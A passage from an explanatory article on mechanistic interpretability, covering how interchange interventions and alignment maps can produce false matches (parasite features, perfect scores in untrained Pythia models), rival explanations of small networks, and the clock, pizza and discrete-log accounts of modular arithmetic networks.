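| The network has room for each variable in the right order, plus a spare unit in every layer | The variables then stay separate | True of most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
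| The network solves the task | The answers then match when nobody intervenes | Depends on the network |

The small network that tests whether two inputs are both 1 is enough to show why the theorem holds. Its hidden units take a different pair of values on each of the four inputs, and it answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. Suppose someone attributes a roundabout algorithm to it:

- $V$ is 1 if the two inputs differ, and 0 if they are the same.
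- The answer is "yes" if $V$ is 0 and the first input is 1.

This algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs, although nothing in the network compares them. To make it match anyway, we build a map that gives each hidden state a code of two numbers:

| Input | Code | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | (1, 1) | 0 |
| [0, 1] | (2, 2) | 1 |
| [1, 0] | (3, 3) | 1 |
| [1, 1] | (4, 4) | 0 |

The first number in the code stands for $V$, so 1 and 4 mean "same" while 2 and 3 mean "different". The second number is spare. Suppose the base input is [1, 0] and the source input is [0, 0]. Replacing the base's first number with the source's produces the code (1, 3). The algorithm predicts "yes", because $V$ becomes 0 while the first input remains 1. No input has the code (1, 3), so we can translate it back into any unused hidden state. We choose $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 2$, which add up to 4, and the network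 answers "yes".

There are 16 possible swaps. Four use the same input as base and source, so they change nothing. The other 12 produce new codes, of which three must give the answer "yes" and nine must give "no". There are enough hidden states that give each answer, so all 16 swaps succeed. The network's weights are unchanged, and only the map compares the inputs.

The proof by Sutter, Minder and colleagues does this layer by layer for networks of any size. Each number in a code identifies the whole input, so it also determines the value of any proposed variable. Codes that arise only from swaps have no natural meaning, so the map can send each one to a state with the required answer. The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples, or that a map found this way would work on new ones.

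### Perfect scores in untrained models

Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained maps of different complexity to see whether the problem arises in practice. The simplest were linear, as in ordinary distributed alignment search. The others were reversible neural networks, which can run backwards to recover the original state.

One experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Of the four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task.

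With the reversible networks, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in untrained, randomly initialised models of all four sizes, even though these models could not do the task. Accuracy was measured on sentences outside the map's training data, so the map had not simply memorised individual sentences. The result also goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

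The complexity of the map was more informative than the score. In the largest model, an eight-layer reversible network used as the map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to get the answers right only at around step 3,000. As training continued, reversible networks with one or two layers became sufficient, and by the end a linear map came close to a perfect score. Training apparently made the relevant information much easier to extract and change.

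The same happened in small networks on the equality task, which asks whether two pairs of objects are alike. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiments with distributed alignment search. With a reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the method no longer showed where the network makes its comparisons. An untrained network scored over 80%.

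Flexible maps did not always produce a match. An algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map, even though the theorem implies that a suitable map should exist. With only 1,000 training examples, a reversible network could fit its training data with over 99% accuracy. With 1.28 million examples, it could not get above 55% even on the training data, probably because it was too small to represent the complicated map that the proof describes. In practice, a very flexible map makes false matches much easier to find, but it does not produce every match that the theorem allows.

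### The case for linear maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which rules out the roundabout algorithm. With [1, 0] as the base, the algorithm predicts "yes" when $V$ comes from [0, 0] or [1, 1], and "no" when it comes from [0, 1]. Under a linear map, the effect of a swap depends linearly on the difference between source and base, and the difference for [0, 1] is the sum of the differences for [0, 0] and [1, 1]. If each of those two swaps raises the network's total above the threshold, the swap from [0, 1] raises it further, so the network answers "yes" where the algorithm predicts "no".

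Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested linear maps on networks they had trained to use a known algorithm. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. The first algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match, checks whether the middle and last pairs both match, and answers "yes" if either check succeeds. The second checks whether the middle pair matches, checks whether either outer pair matches, and answers "yes" if both checks succeed. In the relevant layer of a network trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps gave the first a perfect score and the second about 0.75. In a network trained to use the second, the second scored perfectly and the first about 0.65. When reversible networks replaced the linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in both trained networks.

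This is good evidence that linear maps can distinguish between algorithms, although the training method had made the task easier by putting each variable into its own group of neurons. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this separation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged on a circle in language models and numbers arranged on a helix. If a network stores a variable in a form that linear maps cannot isolate, a low score may only mean that the researcher used the wrong kind of map. The dilemma in their title is that more flexible maps might isolate the variable but can also match almost any algorithm to the network.

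### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues explain how with a thought experiment. A language model produces "is" after "The key next to the counter" and "are" after "The keys next to the counter", so some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. They then add a neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot change the model's behaviour.

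Suppose the rest of the relevant state is a single number, which leads to "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive:

| Sentence | Gender neuron | Verb number | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man next to the counter | −1 | −1 | is |
| The woman next to the counter | 1 | −1 | is |

Someone now proposes the absurd algorithm that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. When a linear map swaps one variable, the new state is

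$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \big(r \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big)\, w$$

where $r$ is the direction in which the map measures the difference between the two inputs, and $w$ is the direction in which it then moves the state. Let $r = (1, 0)$, which measures only gender, and $w = (1, 1)$, which changes gender and verb number together. With the man as base and the woman as source, the difference between the states is (2, 0), so the measured difference is 2 and the map adds (2, 2). The new state is (1, 1), and the model writes "are", as the absurd algorithm predicts. Swapping in the other direction gives (−1, −3) and "is", which is also what it predicts.

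The gender neuron still affects nothing in the model. The map itself carried the information from gender to verb number. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. A parasite feature requires one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output, with no causal connection between them in the model's normal operation.

A rotation has less freedom than other linear maps because it has to measure and move along the same direction. In this example, a rotation by 45 degrees would bring the state to (0, 0), on the border between "is" and "are". But if the gender neuron took the values −3 and 3, the same rotation would bring the state to (0, 2), and the model would write "are". Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved general versions of both results. For linear maps, the inputs within each group must be close together relative to the distance between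 the groups, so that a swap within a group doesn't change the answer. Rotations need the groups to be farther apart because they cannot amplify the separation.

The algorithm about gender is unlikely to convince anyone, since the model writes "is" after both sentences without intervention. That makes it a useful test, because any success must be spurious. The researchers looked for it in real models with a map that rotates the state and then linearly adjusts two of the new coordinates. They found strong effects in Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap with this map multiplied the odds of the verb that the false rule predicts by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best pure rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by 12 or 13. Rotations alone may therefore produce spurious successes in real models too, although the researchers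 left that question open.

The other case study, on carrying in two-digit addition, is more worrying because the proposed variable is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64 to get 91, which involves a carry. Replacing the supposed carry variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer to 81, and with the more flexible map it usually does. But as the previous section described, removing the two dimensions that the map used barely affected the model's addition. Removing two random dimensions had no measurable effect.

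Another check further weakens the case for the carry variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained new maps in which the same carry variable changes the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. Each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. With an amount of 3, for example, the swap above should turn 91 into 88, which makes no sense as a step in addition. If the method can find a carry worth 3 as easily as a carry worth 10, its success with 10 is weak evidence that the model carries in this way. The model may still have a carry variable in some other form.

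The angle between directions can also help identify parasitic cases. When the researchers applied the same kind of map to genuine agreement between subject and verb, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could line up with the direction that changed the verb. In both parasitic cases, the corresponding directions were at right angles. A right angle is therefore a useful warning sign, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out that two causally unrelated directions need not be at right angles, so this check could miss a parasitic case.

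### Several explanations with perfect scores

Even without elaborate maps, the tests may fail to single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR. The candidate algorithms combined the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. For XOR, one algorithm checks whether at least one input is on but not both. Another checks whether the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first.

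They first searched the network for circuits that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. They also worked in the other direction, taking two of the 56 candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with a combined 159 different assignments of variables to neurons.

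These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement about what the network does. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Many of the circuits could therefore be versions of one mechanism that differ by a few connections. The finding that two different algorithms passed is harder to dismiss, because the researchers had already excluded trivial differences such as swapping 0 and 1.

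As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of successful assignments for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Every network had more than one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, though the reduction stopped being significant after four operations. This gives some hope that language models, which use the same weights for many tasks, have fewer interpretations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so we don't know how far these results apply to them.

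How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues compare competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. If an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it, several can be equally good. Someone who wanted to change the tens digit in Llama's answers could even use the parasitic carry variable. But that variable would mislead anyone who wanted to know how Llama adds, or what removing that part of the model would do.

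### Simplicity and new inputs

Researchers have suggested several ways to make the tests stricter. The most direct is to limit the complexity of the map. This rules out the coding trick behind the theorem, and it would have prevented the perfect scores in untrained Pythia models. But it cannot rule out parasites, which need only a linear map, or the rival explanations of the XOR network, whose maps just divide the activations of a few neurons into 0 and 1.

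There is also no agreed way to decide how much accuracy should justify a more complex map. An older debate concerned probes, models that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to work out the property even if the network doesn't use it. Researchers tried to measure how much a probe could memorise and to penalise it for complexity, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues observe that this never settled the question. Choosing the simplest circuit or algorithm has similar problems. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one additional unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation, and in their experiments more than one explanation remained after they selected for simplicity.

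Geiger, Harding and Icard would also ask whether a translation still works on new inputs. The Pythia experiment shows that this test can be powerful if the inputs are different enough. The perfect scores in untrained models came from new sentences, but with people's names that had also appeared in the map's training data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a successful map for the untrained model. For the trained model, a reversible network still scored perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. The test therefore separated a model that could do the task from one that could not, even when the map was very flexible.

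Parasites can pass this test, however. In another experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B judged whether short reviews such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" were positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make the topic determine the judgement, with entertainment as positive and food as negative. They then tested it with nouns and adjectives absent from its training data. Swapping the topics still increased the odds of the judgement predicted by this false rule, relative to the other judgement, by a factor of about 37. The model does have a direction that separates food from entertainment and another that controls the judgement, and both work for new words. Connecting them therefore produces a false variable that generalises well. Removing the supposed variable, or trying to connect it to an output that makes no sense, is more likely to reveal the problem.

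New inputs also cannot help decide between rival explanations when no untested inputs remain. XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the explanations give the correct output for each.

### Speed of learning

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, defines whether a network implements an algorithm by how quickly it learns related tasks. Researchers have found parts that correspond to an algorithm's steps in only a few networks, perhaps because most networks have no such parts, so Morrison proposes a test that doesn't require finding them. The idea comes from research on transfer learning, which found that a new task takes less time to learn when the learner can reuse something from an old one.

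A network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10 might double the input and add two ($2x + 2$), or add one and double the result ($2(x + 1)$). The two procedures agree on every input. Interchange interventions cannot distinguish them either, because each procedure has one intermediate value that completely determines the answer. Replacing that value with the one computed from another input, the source, should produce the source's answer under either procedure.

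The algorithms $2x + 2$ and $2(x + 1)$ give the same outputs but differ in how easily one can modify them. Changing $2x + 2$ into $4x + 2$ takes one adjustment, from doubling to quadrupling, whereas changing it into $4x + 4$ takes two. The reverse holds for $2(x + 1)$, since $4x + 4$ is $4(x + 1)$, while $4x + 2$ is $4(x + \tfrac{1}{2})$. A network that had memorised four answers would need four adjustments in either case. Morrison expects a network to take longer to learn the new task when it needs more adjustments.

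Morrison trained two networks with the same architecture but different initial weights on the original task, and then trained them further on six others. One network learned tasks such as $4x + 4$ and $8x + 8$ faster, and the other learned tasks such as $4x + 2$ and $8x + 2$ faster. By Morrison's definition, the first network does not implement $2x + 2$ but might implement $2(x + 1)$, and the reverse holds for the other. If this is right, two networks can give practically the same answers but use different algorithms, and researchers can discover this without locating any variables.

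But learning speed also depends on other things, such as the size of the initial error. For the four inputs, the original answers differ from those of $4x + 2$ by 2, 4, 6 and 8, and from those of $4x + 4$ by 4, 6, 8 and 10. The average squared error at the start is therefore 30 for $4x + 2$ and 54 for $4x + 4$. A network might learn $4x + 2$ faster because it has less to correct. The network that learned $4x + 4$ faster is more interesting, since it did so despite starting with a larger error on that task. Even then, doubling the weights and bias of the output unit turns any network for the original task into one for $4x + 4$, whatever happens in the earlier layers, so the number of adjustments to a formula does not measure how far the weights have to move.

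The test can count against an algorithm if changes that would be easy to make to it turn out to be slow for the network to learn, and against pure memorisation if the network learns some related tasks much faster than others. It cannot establish that the remaining candidate is correct, so Morrison writes only that a network "might" implement it. Morrison also accepts that, on this definition, the algorithm depends on the network's learning rule and training data. Two networks with identical weights, activations and swap results could then implement different algorithms because their developers would train them further in different ways.

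## The same algorithm in different weights

Morrison's two networks had the same architecture and gave practically the same answers, but they probably used different procedures. Networks with different weights can also use the same procedure, and in the simplest cases a line of algebra proves this.

### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units computes a sum:

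$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the input weights and bias of unit $j$, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $a_j$ holds the unit's output weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) derives two symmetries from this formula. One is that renumbering the hidden units, moving all of a unit's weights together, doesn't change the function, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. The $m$ hidden units have $m!$ orderings, where $m! = m \times (m-1) \times \dots \times 1$. This is 2 for the two hidden units of the XOR network and a 1,167-digit number for a layer of 512 units.

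The other symmetry depends on ReLU. For any positive number $c$, ReLU($cz$) equals $c$ times ReLU($z$), so one can multiply a unit's input weights and bias by $c$ and divide its output weights by $c$. In the XOR network, for example, we can scale $h_2$ by ten:

$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10), \quad y = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - 0.2h_2)$$

On [1, 1], $h_2$ is 10 instead of 1, but the network still subtracts 2 and outputs 0. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scaling factor for each hidden unit, in addition to the $m!$ orderings. Reordering preserves the output with any nonlinear function, but rescaling does not with some common alternatives to ReLU, such as tanh.

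Some networks have further redundancies. For instance, if a unit's input is never positive, the unit always outputs 0, so its output weights can take any value without changing the network's output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that a non-negligible share of weight settings has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, but does not establish how common the exceptions are.

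A learned algorithm therefore can't be identical to a particular set of weights. If "count the ones and take two away if both are on" describes the XOR network, it also describes every reordered and rescaled copy. It is easy to accept that these copies use the same algorithm, because they differ only in the numbering of their units and the scale of their activations. It is harder to tell whether networks trained from different random starting weights do. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* notes that such networks end up with weights that are far apart even though they express similar functions, and that matching up their units may remove some of this distance. Researchers have studied the remaining differences in most detail for one small task.

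### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, one adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. Hours on a clock work this way with $p = 12$, so three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer to do this for $p = 113$ and then worked out how it did so. Their account has four steps:

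1. The embedding places each number on a circle. At frequency $k$, each step from one number to the next is a turn of $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The number $a$ therefore sits at the angle $w_k a$, and the embedding holds the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine the two points into one whose angle is the sum of their angles.
3. The output weights compare this point with the point for each candidate answer $c$, which gives $\cos(w_k(a + b - c))$.
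4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results.

The score for each candidate is therefore

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

When $c$ is the correct remainder, the angle is a whole number of turns for every $k$, so each cosine reaches its maximum of 1.

The network has the cosine and sine of each angle but not the angle itself, so steps 2 and 3 rely on trigonometric identities. For step 2 they are

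$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

If $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$, the sum is 9, so the right answer modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 206 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 103 degrees, which is the position of 2.

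The scores for the seven candidates are:

| Candidate | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With only frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every other candidate scores −0.5. The gap grows because each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order. The neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, 5 and 6 at frequency 2, and 0 and 4 at frequency 3, so no other candidate is close to 2 on every circle. Using several frequencies matters more for larger $p$. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998.

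### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

The trained network used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each has a cosine and a sine, so under this account the output weights should depend on ten directions in the MLP block's activations. A reconstruction of those weights from ten such directions had an error of less than 0.55%. For 433 of the block's 512 neurons, a formula in a single frequency explained over 85% of the neuron's variance.

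Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is close to 0 when the network assigns high probability to the right answers. Guessing at random among 113 numbers gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
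| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | $0.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The improvements in the table are tiny in absolute terms, but they are evidence against the network using some other procedure that only resembled this one, because deleting everything outside the account should then have made performance worse. These removal results are stronger evidence than a high score for a fitted alignment map, since the parasitic carry variable in Llama failed this kind of test.

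Other networks trained on the same task give broadly similar results, but with different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which studies a simpler network without attention, explains how the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network learns. Two networks can therefore follow all four steps with no frequencies in common. Reordering and rescaling cannot turn one into the other, because neither operation changes the frequency a neuron responds to. Calling the procedure "the same" in this case means ignoring a difference in what the neurons compute.

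### How the procedure replaced memorisation

The network was trained on only 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, about 3,800. It soon got all of these right, but it did badly on the other pairs for thousands more epochs (passes through the training data), before fairly suddenly getting those right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Nanda and colleagues could see what happened in between because they knew which frequencies the finished network would use. They measured how well the network did on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, and how well it did on all pairs with only those frequencies kept.

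Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs. Its loss on them fell whether or not the experimenters removed the five frequencies, so it wasn't yet using them. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, removing the frequencies hurt its performance more and more, and its answers improved when it was restricted to those frequencies. The losses of the unmodified network stayed flat, so someone who looked only at its outputs would have seen no progress. Its loss on unseen pairs dropped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the total size of the weights shrank sharply.

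The likely cause is weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training. Once the network has a procedure that works for all pairs and needs smaller weights than memorisation, weight decay favours it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) adds that the leftovers of memorisation act as noise on unseen pairs, so the network can have the general procedure long before it gives good answers. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, weaker weight decay delayed grokking a lot, and networks trained without any pressure towards small weights did not grok at all. With enough training data, the losses on seen and unseen pairs fell together, so there was no delay.

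For thousands of epochs, the network contained parts of two procedures that gave the same answers on the training pairs, so neither procedure alone describes how it worked.

### Averaging instead of adding angles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the procedure above the "clock" and reported that some networks use a different one. They trained two kinds of small transformer with $p = 59$. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention proportions, so its heads could only add the two embeddings. Adding angles requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, as the identities show. Of the two, only ordinary attention can do this, because its proportions depend on the input and multiply whatever the head copies.

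The alternative starts with the point halfway between the two numbers:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

where $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for $a$ and $b$ on the circle. The part in brackets has half the angle that the network needs. The factor in front can be negative, in which case the midpoint lies in the opposite direction. Doubling the angle solves both problems, since two opposite directions have the same angle once doubled. ReLU units can do this approximately, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is never more than 0.17 away from $\cos 2t$, and two ReLUs make an absolute value: $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$. The resulting score for each candidate is approximately

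$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues called this the "pizza", because the midpoints lie inside the circle and the network has to determine which slice each one is in. The score is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between the two inputs. The problem is that this factor can be close to 0. With $p = 7$ and frequency 1, both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 should give 2:

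| Sum | Clock: right answer, nearest rival | Pizza: right answer, nearest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | 1, 0.62 | 0.90, 0.56 |
| 6 + 3 | 1, 0.62 | 0.22, 0.14 |

The right answer still scores highest for 6 + 3, but by only 0.08, so a little noise could change the result. The problem is worse on an ordinary clock face, where 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so no later step can distinguish the two sums, 8 and 10.

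Using several frequencies makes up for this. At frequency 2, the numbers 6 and 3 are neighbours and the factor is 0.90, and at frequency 3 it is 0.62. The total score for the right answer is 1.75, compared with 0.22 for the next-highest-scoring answer. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect in the network with constant attention. When they kept only one circle from its embedding, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles (the six strongest directions) it got 91.4%. They also found three weaker circles on which the angles were doubled, so that pairs almost opposite each other on a main circle were close together. With all six circles the network made no mistakes, although the weaker ones contributed little to its final predictions.

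Two further measurements distinguished the networks. After isolating one circle in the network with constant attention, the experimenters found that the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. They also compared how each score responds to small changes in the two embeddings. The responses should match if a network averages the two inputs, because averaging treats them alike, but they should generally differ if it multiplies them. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the result was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the one with ordinary attention.

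Zhong and colleagues then gradually varied the share of ordinary attention. At a fixed width, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as this share rose, and wider networks switched at a larger share. Some may have used the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others. But most of the networks they trained fit neither description. Only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of deeper ones did. The others solved the task with lines or more complicated curves, which nobody had explained in detail.

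### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number from 0 to 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 1 when divided by 5. The first remainder allows 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, and the second allows 1, 6 and 11, so the number must be 11. Mathematicians call such evenly spaced sets cosets.

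This doesn't work directly for 7, 59 or 113, because they are prime and have no factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues therefore use "approximate cosets", sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for some frequency. With $p = 7$, a neuron at frequency 1 might be active when the answer is 1, 2 or 3, and one at frequency 2 when it is 5, 2 or 6. Only 2 is in both sets. In the proposed algorithm, a network uses several random frequencies, has groups of neurons that each detect an approximate coset containing the answer, and adds up their outputs.

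The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that $m$ random frequencies give a probability of at least $\rho$ that the right answer beats every rival by more than $\delta m$, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of possible answers. For $n = 113$, a probability of 90% and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. For ten times as many answers, eight are enough. The number grows with the logarithm of $n$, and the trained networks followed this pattern over a wide range of sizes.

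There is also some evidence for cosets in particular. When $n$ was 66, which has several factors, the networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding fit less well. They learned every available frequency, about $n/2$ of them, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding changes this.

The unifying algorithm describes which groups of numbers around the answer neurons respond to, but not how the network gets from $a$ and $b$ to those responses, which is the step where the clock and the pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a method for searching a graph, which remains the same method whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a linked list or a queue. The comparison is fair, but it means that both sides could be right, since the networks could share a template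 and still differ in how they carry it out.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the networks differ little even in that step. They looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons, before the ReLU, and grouped the neurons by frequency. These inputs should trace a circle, with one point for each possible sum, if attention had already added the angles, but fill a disc if the network had only averaged the embeddings. The networks they examined included a clock published by Zhong and colleagues, and its inputs formed a disc in the frequency group they plotted. Two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, as in the pizza.

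They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. Neurons that average the two inputs should respond most strongly when the two numbers are equal. In both kinds of transformer, most neurons did so, at least approximately, and the distributions of these pairs were very similar. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, the neurons responded most strongly to all sorts of pairs, and their inputs formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened version of the torus, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

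They support this with a theorem, but the theorem assumes that each neuron's input is one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$. Such a sum cannot contain the products that the clock needs, so the assumption already excludes the clock, and the argument depends on how well the assumption fits real networks. It fits most first-layer neurons very well, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention also receive a term that depends on $a + b$, so attention does contribute some multiplication. Their own statistics also show a very strong difference between the two kinds of transformer on the test of whether the two inputs have matching effects, though some individual networks overlap. Any account of these networks must also explain why, when Zhong and colleagues isolated circles, the pizza network failed at particular distances between $a$ and $b$, while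 the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance.

The two kinds of network probably differ in degree. Both use averaging, and one also uses some multiplication by attention. This is compatible with the original account by Nanda and colleagues, who said only that the attention heads and the MLP block together add the angles. It conflicts with the more specific claim that attention adds them by itself.

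### Multiplication as addition

Networks can also learn the same algorithm for different tasks. In modular multiplication, a network outputs the remainder when $a \times b$ is divided by a fixed number. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that networks trained on this task use all frequencies about equally, while networks trained on addition use only a handful. This suggested that the procedure for multiplication was quite different and harder to understand.

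Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the frequencies only looked dense because researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. When $p$ is prime, one can write every number from 1 to $p - 1$ as a power of a single number. For $p = 7$, that number can be 3:

| Power of 3 | $3^0$ | $3^1$ | $3^2$ | $3^3$ | $3^4$ | $3^5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

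The exponent is called the discrete logarithm. To multiply two numbers, one adds their exponents and keeps the remainder after dividing by 6. For 5 × 4, the exponents are 5 and 4. Their sum is 9, which leaves remainder 3, so the answer is $3^3$, or 6 modulo 7. This matches the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. A network that places the numbers on a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 can multiply by adding angles.

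Nguyen trained the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues on multiplication with $p = 113$. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding had no dominant frequencies, and none of the 512 neurons had at least 85% of its energy at a single frequency. With the numbers ordered by their discrete logarithms, four frequencies were dominant and 496 neurons met that threshold. Nguyen found the pattern for ten primes and in about 80% of the training runs for $p = 113$.

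The embedding has a separate row for each number, so training can put each row in the right place without the network having to calculate logarithms. This might also explain why, in the earlier paper *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, a transformer already trained on addition could learn multiplication, but a network given only the embedding from addition failed to. If Nguyen is right, the later steps are nearly the same for both tasks and the embedding is the part that has to change.

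The evidence is weaker than for addition because Nguyen describes patterns in the embedding and activations but does not remove the four frequencies to see whether the network fails. Still, a random reordering of the numbers would be very unlikely to make almost every neuron respond to a single frequency. The result also shows how much the translation matters, since researchers who used the ordinary order saw two unrelated procedures where there may be only one.

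### How many algorithms there are

How many algorithms these networks use depends on how much detail a description includes:

| Description of an addition network | Networks that count as different |
|---|---|
| It gives the right remainder | None |
| It places numbers on several circles and chooses the answer that fits them all | Those that use something other than circles |
| It combines two points by adding angles, or by averaging | Clock and pizza |
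| It uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | Those with other frequencies |
| It has these particular weights | Every reordered or rescaled copy |

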